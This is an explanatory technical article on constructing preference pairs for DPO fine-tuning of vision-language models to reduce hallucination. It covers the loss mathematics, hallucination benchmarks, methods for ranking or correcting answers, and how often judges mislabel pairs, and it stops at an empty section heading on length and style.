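# Constructing preference data for fine-tuning vision-language models

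## What a preference pair is and how training uses it

A vision-language model is a language model that takes an image and text as input and writes text. People use these models to describe photographs, answer questions about charts and solve problems that include a picture. Developers first train such a model on example answers, and many then train it further on preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same question about the same image, one better than the other. Training on these pairs makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Most research on them is meant to stop models from describing things that aren't in the image. Much of this research uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model released in 2023, while later work also covers newer families such as Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL.

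### The model and its mistakes

A vision-language model usually has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors. A connector converts these vectors into the format of the language model's word vectors. The language model takes the converted vectors and the question as input and writes the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) presents a simple example, the first LLaVA. Its encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, its language model is Vicuna, and its connector is a single matrix $W$ that maps the image features $Z_v$ to visual tokens $H_v = W Z_v$. Newer models use different parts in the same layout. For example, *HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists SigLIP among the encoders and Qwen2 among the language models.

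LLaVA's training has two stages, which *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) sets out. At first only the connector learns, from images with captions. Training then continues on a large collection of instructions with answers, many of which GPT-4 wrote. This second stage is supervised fine-tuning, that is, training a model to reproduce given answers. For an image $m$, a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens, the loss is

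$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, m, y_{<i})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token, and $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. The loss falls as the model gives the tokens of the example answer higher probability.

A model that has gone through both stages still hallucinates, meaning that it writes statements the image does not support. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) lists imagined objects, wrong spatial relationships and wrong categories among these errors, and notes that they occur even when the encoder produces good features and the language model is factually reliable on its own. Part of the cause is that the model has learned which words tend to appear together. After writing "kitchen", it may mention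 a sink because kitchens usually have one, even if the photograph shows none.

*VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a model is asked how many planes are visible in a photograph of four planes in the sky. The correct answer is "There are four planes visible in the image", and a wrong one is "There are six planes visible in the image". Supervised fine-tuning uses only the correct sentence. It raises the probability of "four" after "There are", and because probabilities sum to one, the combined probability of all other words falls by the same amount. The loss has no term that specifically lowers the probability of "six", even if the model tends to make that mistake.

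A preference pair consists of an image $m$, a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). Training should make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

### From the pair to a loss

The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed for text-only language models. Their derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a reward $r$, a number for its quality, and that the probability of someone preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the difference:

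$$p(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,m,y_w) - r(x,m,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a reward advantage of 2 gives 0.88.

The second ingredient is the goal of training. The model should earn a high reward without drifting far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,m,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,m)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,m)\big]$$

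Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, prompts and answers that the model writes. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the average, over answers drawn from $\pi_\theta$, of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as those probabilities become more different. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

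This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ and rearranging turns it into the divergence between $\pi_\theta$ and the distribution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x,m) = \frac{1}{Z(x,m)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,m)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,m,y)\Big)$$

plus a term that does not depend on $\pi_\theta$. The divergence is smallest, namely zero, when $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$. The best model is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down by its reward. The factor $Z(x,m)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would require a sum over every possible answer, which is hopelessly expensive, but DPO never needs it. Solving the equation for the reward gives

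$$r(x,m,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x,m) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x,m) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,m)\big]$$

and in the difference between two rewards for the same image and prompt, the $Z$ terms cancel. Putting the trained model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability yields the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(M), \qquad M = \beta\,\big[\rho(y_w,m) - \rho(y_l,m)\big]$$

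Here $\rho(y,m)$ is the log-ratio of an answer $y$, that is, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x,m)$ minus $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,m)$. It measures how much more or less likely the answer has become since training began. An answer's log-ratio times $\beta$ is its implicit reward, and the difference $M$ is the pair's margin. The share of pairs with a positive margin is the reward accuracy, which researchers often watch during training. Training minimises the average loss over a dataset.

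The gradient of the loss gives the direction of each update:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-M)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,m) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x,m)\big]$$

A training step moves against this gradient, so it raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-M)$ weights each pair, and is close to 1 when the model orders the pair badly and close to 0 when it already separates the pair widely. Rafailov and colleagues found this weight necessary in their text experiments because without it the model's writing could degenerate.

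### A worked example

Let $\beta$ be 0.1, the default in the original DPO experiments. Before the first training step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is 0. Every pair therefore has margin 0, loss $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$ and weight 0.5, no matter how good or bad its answers are.

Suppose after some training the chosen answer's log-ratio has risen by 5 and the rejected answer's has fallen by 15. The margin is $0.1 \times (5 + 15) = 2$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(2) = 0.127$. The weight on the pair's gradient is $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$, less than a quarter of its initial value of 0.5.

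| Change in chosen log-ratio | Change in rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| +5 | −15 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| −5 | −25 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| −15 | +5 | −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |

Changes of this size are moderate per token. A log-ratio of −15 means that the rejected answer has become about three million times less likely, but if the answers are 20 tokens long, each token of the rejected answer has lost about half its probability on average, and the probability of each token of the chosen answer has risen by a little over a quarter.

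The third row of the table shows that DPO can reduce its loss by making both answers less likely, provided that the rejected one falls further. The chosen answer is less likely than it was before training, yet the loss is the same as in the second row, because it depends only on the difference. This matters for every method of building pairs. The probability that the two answers lose goes to answers outside the pair, and the loss does not measure whether those are any good.

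With $\beta = 0.5$, the same log-ratios would give a margin of 10 and a weight of 0.00005. A larger $\beta$ brings a pair's weight close to zero after a smaller departure from the reference model, which is how the penalty for drifting works in practice.

### The loss token by token

A language model assigns a probability to an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so the log-ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

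$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x,m)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,m)} = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, m, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, m, y_{<i})}$$

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) rederived DPO from this sum, treating each token as a separate decision. They concluded that DPO can assign some credit or blame to individual tokens even though the label covers the whole answer. How much it can assign depends on the pair.

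In the answers "There are four planes visible" and "There are six planes visible", the words "There" and "are" follow the same image, question and preceding words. Assuming for simplicity that each word is one token, their terms are equal in both answers. The subtraction in the margin cancels these terms and their gradients, so the pair doesn't train the model on how to open the sentence.

At the third word, the two responses still share the same context but use different words, "four" and "six". A language model computes each word's probability by exponentiating a raw score (a logit) and dividing by a total over the vocabulary. That total is the same for both words because the context is the same, so it cancels when their log probabilities are subtracted, leaving the score of "four" minus the score of "six". The update at this position pushes those two scores in opposite directions and has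 no direct effect on the score of "five", so the pair would give little help to a model whose usual mistake is "five".

After the third word, the contexts differ, with "planes" following "There are four" in one answer and "There are six" in the other. The two terms for "planes" are therefore different quantities and do not cancel. Their gradients make "planes" more likely after "four" and less likely after "six". Early in training, this effect is small as long as the model is nearly certain of "planes" in both contexts. It can be larger in a long answer, where many words follow the first difference.

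Suppose the reference model gives "four" a probability of 0.30 and "six" 0.20, and training moves them to 0.60 and 0.05. The model now strongly favours the right number, but the third word has contributed only $0.1 \times (\log 2 + \log 4) = 0.21$ to the margin. If the other words contribute nothing, the loss is 0.595 and the weight is still 0.45. Answers that differ in dozens of tokens can build up a large margin from many small shifts, which may have nothing to do with the image. Wadhawan and colleagues give "Five planes can be seen in the image" as a rejected answer with a different style. It differs from "There are four planes visible in the image" from the first word on, so nothing cancels, and the margin mixes the contrast between four and five with a difference in sentence structure.

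The opposite extreme is a pair of identical answers. Their terms cancel, so the margin stays at 0 and the loss at 0.693 however the model's weights change. The gradient is therefore zero, and the pair contributes nothing to training.

### On-policy answers

The answers in a preference pair can come from a person, another model, or the model in training. An on-policy answer is one that the model in training is reasonably likely to write itself. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) call an answer on-policy if $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,m) > \epsilon$ for a small positive threshold $\epsilon$, and off-policy otherwise. In reinforcement learning, the term covers only answers sampled from the current version of the model. The looser definition suits DPO because its answers are collected before training starts.

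No single threshold $\epsilon$ works for both one-word replies and full descriptions, because an answer's total probability shrinks as it gets longer. If the model gives the tokens of a 100-token answer an average probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about two in ten billion, yet it may be an ordinary answer for that model. Whether the distinction decides how well DPO works is disputed.

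### How researchers measure the result

The tests fall into free description, where a program or a judge looks for invented content, and short questions with a known answer.

CHAIR, from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), compares the objects in a description with the objects that annotators have recorded for the image, usually one from the COCO collection of photographs. It has two variants:

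$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{descriptions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all descriptions}}$$

Lower is better for both. Longer descriptions offer more chances for error, and scores depend heavily on the wording of the request. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found that the first LLaVA's $\text{CHAIR}_s$ rose from 32.7% to 62.7% when they asked for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", while the average length rose from 64 to 91. Newer work often uses other settings. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, requests a detailed description and allows up to 512 new tokens. CHAIR values from different papers are therefore rarely comparable. In *HII-DPO*, Yang and colleagues also object that $\text{CHAIR}_i$ depends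 on how many correct objects a description mentions, so redundant mentions can distort it.

Object HalBench applies the same idea to detailed descriptions. *RLHF-V* (2023) switched to using ChatGPT to extract the objects from the text, and reports that this is more accurate than exact word matching.

AMBER, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, has 1,004 images with annotations of objects, their attributes and the contacts between them. In the descriptive part the prompt is "Describe this image." Besides a CHAIR score and the share of answers with any hallucination (Hal), it reports coverage, the share of the annotated objects that the description mentions:

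$$\text{Cover} = \frac{\text{annotated objects mentioned}}{\text{all annotated objects}}$$

A model can hallucinate less by saying less, so AMBER also measures coverage. In the 2023 results, GPT-4V hallucinated in 30.7% of its answers and Qwen-VL in only 23.6%, but GPT-4V covered 67.1% of the objects and Qwen-VL 49.4%. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in 36.4% of answers at a coverage of 51.0%. A fourth score, Cog, measures how often a model names objects that annotators marked in advance as tempting but absent. AMBER also includes yes-or-no questions about existence, attributes and relations.

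The benchmarks also average scores differently. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that AMBER scores each answer and then averages the scores, while CHAIR on COCO and Object HalBench pool the mentions from all answers before computing a score. Suppose one description gets 1 of 2 objects wrong and another gets 1 of 18 wrong. Pooling gives 10%, and averaging over answers gives 28%. The differences in images, prompts and averaging probably help explain why LLaVA-1.5 has a CHAIR score of 7.8 on AMBER but a $\text{CHAIR}_i$ of 12.7 in the COCO test that Zhou and colleagues ran.

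*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) introduced MMHal-Bench, a benchmark of newly written questions about images that penalises hallucination in the answers. Higher scores are better, and Zhou and colleagues report 2.42 for LLaVA-1.5.

POPE, also by Li and colleagues, tests for hallucination with questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects that are present. The other half are about absent objects, chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset ("popular"), or from those that most often appear with the objects in the image ("adversarial"). The common version uses three datasets. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that it has 500 images per dataset and six questions per image for each sampling method, or 27,000 questions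 in all.

POPE results often come as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects for which the model answers "yes"). F1 can make a model that always answers "yes" look better than it is. The first LLaVA answered "yes" to 95% of the questions with randomly picked objects and had an accuracy of 54%, barely above guessing, but its F1 was 68.7. AMBER's yes-or-no part avoids this problem by computing precision and recall on the questions whose correct answer is "no", where a model that always answers "yes" has a recall of zero.

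*NaturalBench* (2024) does more to penalize answers that ignore the picture. Each test item has two images and two questions, and each question has a different answer for each image. Its developers searched for pairs of photographs whose captions CLIP or a similar model confuses, had ChatGPT write questions that separate them, and had people check the answers. A model earns credit for question accuracy by answering one question correctly for both images, for image accuracy by answering both questions correctly for one image, and for group accuracy by getting all four answers right. A model that always says "yes" gets a group accuracy of zero, and random guessing on yes-or-no items averages 6.25%. People scored above 90%, while GPT-4o, one of the best of the 55 models tested in 2024, scored more than 50 points lower.

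### The choices in building a pair

The DPO loss doesn't specify what the two answers should contain. The original method was to sample both from the reference model and have people choose the one they preferred. Other methods are possible with images because many datasets already include a correct answer for each picture. A developer can use that answer as the chosen one and have a stronger model insert mistakes into a copy to create the rejected one, as in the POVID and VaPR datasets. Another option is to have an expert correct the errors in an answer from the model being fine-tuned, then use the corrected text as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. The model being fine-tuned can also write both answers.

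Where the answers come from partly determines how they differ. An edited copy can differ from the original only in a number, a colour or an object, in which case most of the sentence before the edit cancels in the loss. Two independent samples usually differ in length, phrasing and the objects they mention, and the model can learn from any of these differences.

Someone or something must also decide which answer is better. For MMHal-Bench's companion training data, people compared two answers and marked the more hallucinated one. *HII-DPO* uses an object detector to check whether the things mentioned in a sentence are in the image. When a mistake is deliberately inserted into an answer, the edited version is the worse one, provided the edit made the sentence false for that image. A wrong decision reverses the sign of the update and trains the model toward the error. Even when the decision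 is correct, if both answers hallucinate, DPO raises the less bad one relative to the other, including any false statements that only it contains.

The Bradley-Terry model treats each label as a draw from a probability, so people would sometimes prefer the other answer. But in a constructed pair, "four" beats "six" every time. No finite margin fits that certainty exactly, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The model then stays near its starting point less because of the formula than because each pair's weight shrinks and the developer limits the number of training steps.

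## Ranking or correcting the model's own answers

A vision-language model that hallucinates only sometimes can produce both the preferred and the rejected answer in a preference pair. Developers can sample several answers to the same question, score them, and pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. They can also correct the errors in a flawed answer and pair the corrected version with the original. Researchers developed most of these methods in 2023 and 2024, using LLaVA-1.5 and other models of that generation. The results from that time are outdated, but the procedures are still in use.

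### Sampling and ranking

A model that always writes its most probable next token (greedy decoding) gives the same answer every time. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to its probability, and the temperature setting controls how often unlikely tokens come up. For a photograph of a clock tower, the same model may write that the clock reads 11:20 in one sample and 12:05 in another. Drawing such samples takes little compute, but it is hard to decide which one is better.

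*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* used crowdworkers to compare a model's replies. It took 10,000 conversations about images and sampled new versions of the last reply at a temperature of 0.7. Crowdworkers read two replies side by side and marked the one with fewer hallucinations. If the replies tied, they chose the more helpful one. The comparisons cost $3,000, or 30 cents each. They have the same form as DPO's pairs, but instead of using DPO, the paper trained a separate reward model on them and then optimized its vision-language model, LLaVA-RLHF, against the reward model with reinforcement learning.

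A stronger model can replace the crowdworkers. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) collected 82,400 instructions about 67,000 images, ranging from requests for descriptions to medical questions and attempts to provoke unsafe replies. At least four models, drawn from a pool of 12, answered each instruction. GPT-4V then rated every answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical acceptability. In each pair of answers to the same instruction, the one with the higher average rating became the chosen answer, and ties were discarded. This produced 399,400 pairs, nearly five per instruction. The first version of the work, *Silkie* (2023), had 80,000 instructions. The trained model, a Qwen-VL-Chat with 7 billion parameters, is also called Silkie. Qwen-VL-Chat was only one of the 12 models in the pool, so it learned mostly from other models' answers.

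GPT-4V's ratings cost about $0.004 per instruction, or roughly $330 for the whole dataset. Li and colleagues compare this with $0.50 per sample for LLaVA-RLHF. LLaVA-RLHF's own figures work out to $0.30 per sample, which is still about 75 times the cost of using GPT-4V.

To see whether the ratings mattered, they also built pairs with two rules that need no judge. One always chose the longest answer, and the other always chose GPT-4V's. The table gives the results for Qwen-VL-Chat on MME's perception tasks and on MM-Vet, a test of combined skills.

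| Training | MME perception | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1439.1 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4V's answers | 1582.5 | 50.7 |
| DPO, longest answer chosen | 1333.5 | 46.8 |
| DPO, GPT-4V's answer always chosen | 1210.0 | 45.9 |
| DPO, answers ranked by GPT-4V's ratings | 1539.6 | 49.9 |

Always choosing GPT-4V's answer lowered the perception score the most, even though simply imitating GPT-4V's answers gave the best score in both columns. The answers were evidently good enough to learn from, so the problem was probably how they were paired. If one model writes every chosen answer and other models write every rejected one, any verbal habit of the first model distinguishes the two groups, and DPO can widen the margin by learning that habit. Ratings avoid this problem because GPT-4V's answer is sometimes rejected and most pairs don't include it.

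### One claim at a time

Whole answers are hard to compare because a long description may contain a dozen claims, and two descriptions may get different ones wrong. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *RLAIF-V* that open models of the time compared whole answers badly, so they gave the models a simpler task.

Their procedure begins by sampling several answers to the same prompt with identical settings and different random seeds. These answers share a style, so their differences are more in content. A language model then splits each answer into atomic claims, meaning statements one can check separately, and leaves out opinions. It also turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, so "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" For these two text-only tasks, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 2,000 examples from the 70B version.

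Next, a vision-language model that serves as the labeler receives the image and one question at a time. Its probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" decide the matter. If "no" is more probable, the claim counts as rejected. The score of an answer $y$ with claims $c_1, \dots, c_k$ is minus the number of rejected claims:

$$S(y) = -\,\big|\{\,j : p_{\text{no}}(c_j) > p_{\text{yes}}(c_j)\,\}\big|$$

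Two answers to the same prompt can form a pair if their scores differ, with the higher-scoring one as the chosen answer. The researchers kept at most two random pairs per instruction. They then dropped pairs with a very short chosen answer, so that the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers differed by less than one word.

The length filter is there because the score subtracts a point for each wrong claim and gives no credit for correct ones. An answer with two wrong claims out of ten scores −2, so it ranks below an answer with one wrong claim out of four, which scores −1 even though a larger share of it is false. Scoring by the share of rejected claims worked less well than scoring by their number. People agreed with 83.3% of the resulting pairs, compared with 96.7% when scoring by number, and the model trained on them hallucinated in 27.1% of its Object HalBench descriptions, compared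 with 13.3%.

Each round of RLAIF-V uses 4,000 instructions and ends with DPO, and the updated model writes the answers for the next round. Yu and colleagues ran four rounds on LLaVA-1.5 7B, with the larger LLaVA-NeXT 34B as labeler. The share of Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 54.5% to 10.5%. Collecting the data took 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and training took 6 hours. Yu and colleagues also had OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model, label its own answers, and its hallucination rate on the same measure fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. The labeler therefore doesn't have to be stronger than the model in training. Checking one claim seems easier for a model than writing a whole description without a mistake.

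Their main ablation removed the splitting into claims. The same LLaVA-NeXT labeler read a long list of criteria and gave each whole answer a single score. People agreed with only 66.7% of the resulting pairs, and LLaVA-1.5 trained on them still hallucinated in 53.1% of descriptions, hardly better than without this training. With claims, the rate in this experiment was 20.6%, or 33.0% with the smaller OmniLMM as the labeler. An equal number of GPT-4V's pairs from VLFeedback gave 37.9%. With the simpler task, OmniLMM thus produced more useful pairs than either stronger model did with the harder one, although the VLFeedback pairs also cover helpfulness and ethics, which Object HalBench doesn't measure.

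### Cheaper scores, and none

CLIP can score a caption against an image without any question or answer. Its two encoders, one for images and one for text, place an image and a fitting caption close together in the same vector space, and the cosine similarity of the two vectors measures how well they match. In *CLIP-DPO*, Ouali, Bulat and colleagues (2024) used this score to rank captions written by small, fast models from the MobileVLM-v2 family. Each model wrote five captions per image, in response to five different prompts. The researchers discarded captions with low similarity, and also long ones, because CLIP was trained mainly on short texts. In one of the final pairs, "A man in orange shirt kicking a soccer ball" is preferred to "A group of people kicking a soccer ball." The researchers trained MobileVLM-v2 models and LLaVA-1.5 7B on about 700,000 samples, without paying for an outside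 model. The restriction to short captions is a limitation, since hallucination is worst in long descriptions.

*Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (2024) introduces CSR, a method that scores answers sentence by sentence. The model proposes several candidates for each sentence, and its own decoder supplies an initial reward for each candidate. CSR adjusts this reward by the sentence's relevance to the image, because the model's confidence in a sentence can come from the text alone, as when it mentions a sink because the text describes a kitchen. The adjusted rewards are used to choose which candidates to continue. The complete answers with the highest and lowest total rewards form the preference pair. After fine-tuning, the updated model generates new candidates.

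SIMA, from *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement* (2024), builds preference pairs using only the model being fine-tuned. The model generates one answer by greedy decoding and another by sampling, then critiques both to choose the better one. Sometimes the two answers are identical, and those pairs provide no training signal.

*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) returns to an outside judge, using a classifier trained only to estimate the probability that an answer contains a hallucination. The method samples several answers per prompt, stores them with the image and a reference answer, and uses the classifier's probabilities to decide which answers are chosen and which are rejected. Training then gives the samples different weights, and the process repeats with new answers.

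AMP, the method introduced in *Automated Multi-level Preference for MLLMs* (2024), ranks answers without a judge. It pairs answers from models of different performance, on the assumption that a larger or otherwise stronger model gives the better answer. Using several models produces a ranking with several levels. Yu and colleagues compared rankings of two to five levels, and four levels gave the best result on every measure.

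The assumption can fail. When GPT-4V rated the models in the VLFeedback pool, LLaVA-1.5 7B averaged 3.95 and the 13B version only 3.06. InstructBLIP's larger version also scored slightly below its smaller one. Always choosing GPT-4V's answer relied on the same assumption, with a much wider gap in ability between the models, yet it lowered Qwen-VL-Chat's perception score by 229 points.

### Correcting the errors

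Ranking identifies the better of the available answers, but all of them may be wrong. If a clock shows 10:50 and the two sampled answers give 11:20 and 12:05, ranking them cannot supply the correct time. *RLHF-V* therefore used annotators to correct the text. The answers came from Muffin, a vision-language model built on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. Annotators replaced each hallucinated segment with a correct one and left the rest unchanged. The dataset has 1,400 pairs of original and corrected answers, with an average of 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments per answer. Of the corrections, 41.2% concern objects, 20.3% positions and 16.5% numbers, and the rest mostly concern attributes and actions.

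Because chosen and rejected answers share most of their words, the pair concentrates on the errors. RLHF-V increases this concentration with a variant called dense DPO, which replaces the plain sum of token log-probabilities with a weighted average:

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i \in U} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, m, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{i \in C} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, m, y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |U| + \gamma |C|$$

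Here $C$ is the set of tokens in corrected segments, $U$ is the set of unchanged tokens, and $\gamma$ is 5. In an answer with 50 unchanged tokens and 10 corrected ones, the corrected tokens carry half of the total weight instead of a sixth. Dividing by $N$ keeps length alone from changing an answer's score.

The benefit of the weighting is doubtful. On a benchmark of 146 prompts, human evaluators found hallucinations in 74.7% of Muffin's answers, compared with 55.5% after the full RLHF-V training and 57.5% with ordinary DPO on the same pairs. The last two results differ by only three answers, which could be due to chance. The ablation also shows that the pairs account for only part of the improvement. RLHF-V includes supervised fine-tuning on VQAv2, a dataset of human-written questions and answers about images, and this step alone lowered the rate to 65.1%.

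Correcting answers seemed to be a good use of the annotators' time. When trained on 200 corrected pairs, the model hallucinated about as often as when trained on roughly ten times as many of LLaVA-RLHF's ranked pairs. But the corrected answers came from Muffin, the model being trained, and the ranked ones came from a different model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of correcting.

HA-DPO, the method in *Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), uses GPT-4 to correct a vision-language model's descriptions of images from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people have described many regions of each photograph. The model first writes a detailed description of an image. GPT-4 receives this description and all the image's annotations, identifies sentences that contradict the annotations, and writes a corrected version.

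At this point the chosen answer is partly in GPT-4's style, while the rejected one is in the original model's style. Training on these pairs with DPO quickly made the model's sentences less fluent, and eventually the model could no longer answer questions and repeated the same word or sentence. Zhao and colleagues fixed this by having GPT-4 rewrite both answers, keeping the false statements in one and the true statements in the other. Both answers are then in GPT-4's style and differ mostly in whether they are true. With these rewritten pairs, the model stayed fluent throughout training.

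Three rewrites for each of 2,000 images gave 6,000 chosen and 6,000 rejected descriptions. GPT-4 also turned descriptions into questions with a right and a wrong answer, which added about 10,000 pairs, for a total of about 16,000. The share of hallucinated sentences in LLaVA-1.5 7B's descriptions fell only from 36.7% to 34.0%, and its cognition score on MME dropped from 355.71 to 313.93. The paper's most impressive result is a rise in MiniGPT-4's POPE accuracy from 51.13% to 86.13%, but before training that model had answered "yes" to 98.66% of the questions.

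### How often judges are wrong

Apart from AMP, every method described so far depends on a person or program that can tell true statements about an image from false ones. The measurements below are from 2023 and 2024, and current models may well judge images better.

| Judge | Task | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Compare whole answers | Agrees with people on 76% | Li and colleagues |
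| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | Score whole answers | People accept 66.7% of pairs | Yu and colleagues |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | Check separate claims | People accept 96.7% of pairs | Yu and colleagues |
| OmniLMM 12B | Check separate claims | People accept 90.0% of pairs | Yu and colleagues |
| CLIP | Rank a true caption above a false one | Right in 59% to 83% of cases | Ouali and colleagues |
| GPT-4 with annotations | Find false sentences | Finds 89.4%; 88.8% of its flags are right | Zhao and colleagues |

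These figures aren't directly comparable. The RLAIF-V experiments counted a pair as correct if people found the chosen answer better than the rejected one or equally good. By that standard, people accepted 92.3% of GPT-4V's pairs from VLFeedback, compared with the 76% in the table. The RLAIF-V percentages in the table are all multiples of one thirtieth, which would fit a sample of only 30 pairs.

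GPT-4V agreed with people on 76% of the VLFeedback comparisons, the same rate at which people agreed with each other. Many pairs have no clear winner. If each rater, including GPT-4V, independently picks the better answer with probability $p$, two raters agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.76 when $p$ is about 0.86. Under this assumption, about 14% of GPT-4V's labels would be wrong.

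The figures for CLIP come from a deliberately hard test. GPT-4 inserted an invented object, a wrong attribute or a wrong relationship into 1,000 good captions. Ouali and colleagues kept only the false captions to which LLaVA-1.5 7B gave a higher probability than the true ones, which left between 61 and 119 for each type of error. LLaVA most needs correcting in these cases. CLIP ranked the true caption higher in 83% of cases with an invented object, but in only 59% of cases with the most difficult type of error. Random guessing would give 50%.

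A judge's accuracy also depends on how much information it has about the image. The last row of the table describes GPT-4 with Visual Genome's annotations, which don't mention everything in a photograph. When people added the missing facts, in a test of about 250 sentences from 20 images, 97.8% of the sentences GPT-4 flagged were false, and it found 92.3% of all the false sentences. HA-DPO's training data relied on the original annotations, so GPT-4 probably "corrected" some true statements too. Yu and colleagues decided against using GPT-4V as the evaluator for a new benchmark because it was often wrong about which objects were present and how many there were. Instead, they gave the text-only GPT-4 a thorough, human-checked description of each image, and people agreed with 96 of 100 verdicts. For MMHal-Bench, which gives GPT-4 much less information, they agreed with 85.

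DPO reacts to wrong labels in a way that follows from its loss. Suppose many pairs contrast the same true and false statements, and a share $\varepsilon$ of them has the labels reversed. Before training, every pair has the same weight, so the reversed pairs cancel an equal number of correct ones and $1 - 2\varepsilon$ of the push toward the true statement remains. With 14% reversed, that is 72%. As the model learns, the correct pairs lose weight and the reversed ones gain it. With a margin of $M$ for the correct pairs and $-M$ for the reversed ones, the two groups balance when

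$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-M) = \varepsilon\,\sigma(M), \qquad \text{so} \qquad M = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

This margin is about 1.8 for $\varepsilon = 0.14$ and about 3.4 when one label in 30 is wrong. Random errors therefore slow and limit learning, but the model still moves toward the truth as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If a judge reports a sink in every kitchen, its wrong labels all favor answers that mention a sink, and the model learns the same mistake.

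### Errors in both answers

Even a perfect judge can only choose among the answers it is given. In the human evaluation for RLAIF-V, 67.1% of LLaVA-1.5 7B's answers contained a hallucination. If all prompts were equally hard, two randomly sampled answers to the same prompt would both contain one 45% of the time. The real share is higher because prompts differ in difficulty and errors are concentrated on the hard ones.

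Drawing more samples helps if the model is sometimes right. If it gets a fact wrong in 90% of its samples, ten samples will all contain the error about 35% of the time. If it always gets the fact wrong, both answers in every pair contain the error, so no pair contrasts it with the true statement. RLAIF-V may then score an answer with two errors above one with three. Human correction doesn't have this limit, because an annotator can write down a fact that the model has never produced.

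### Length and style

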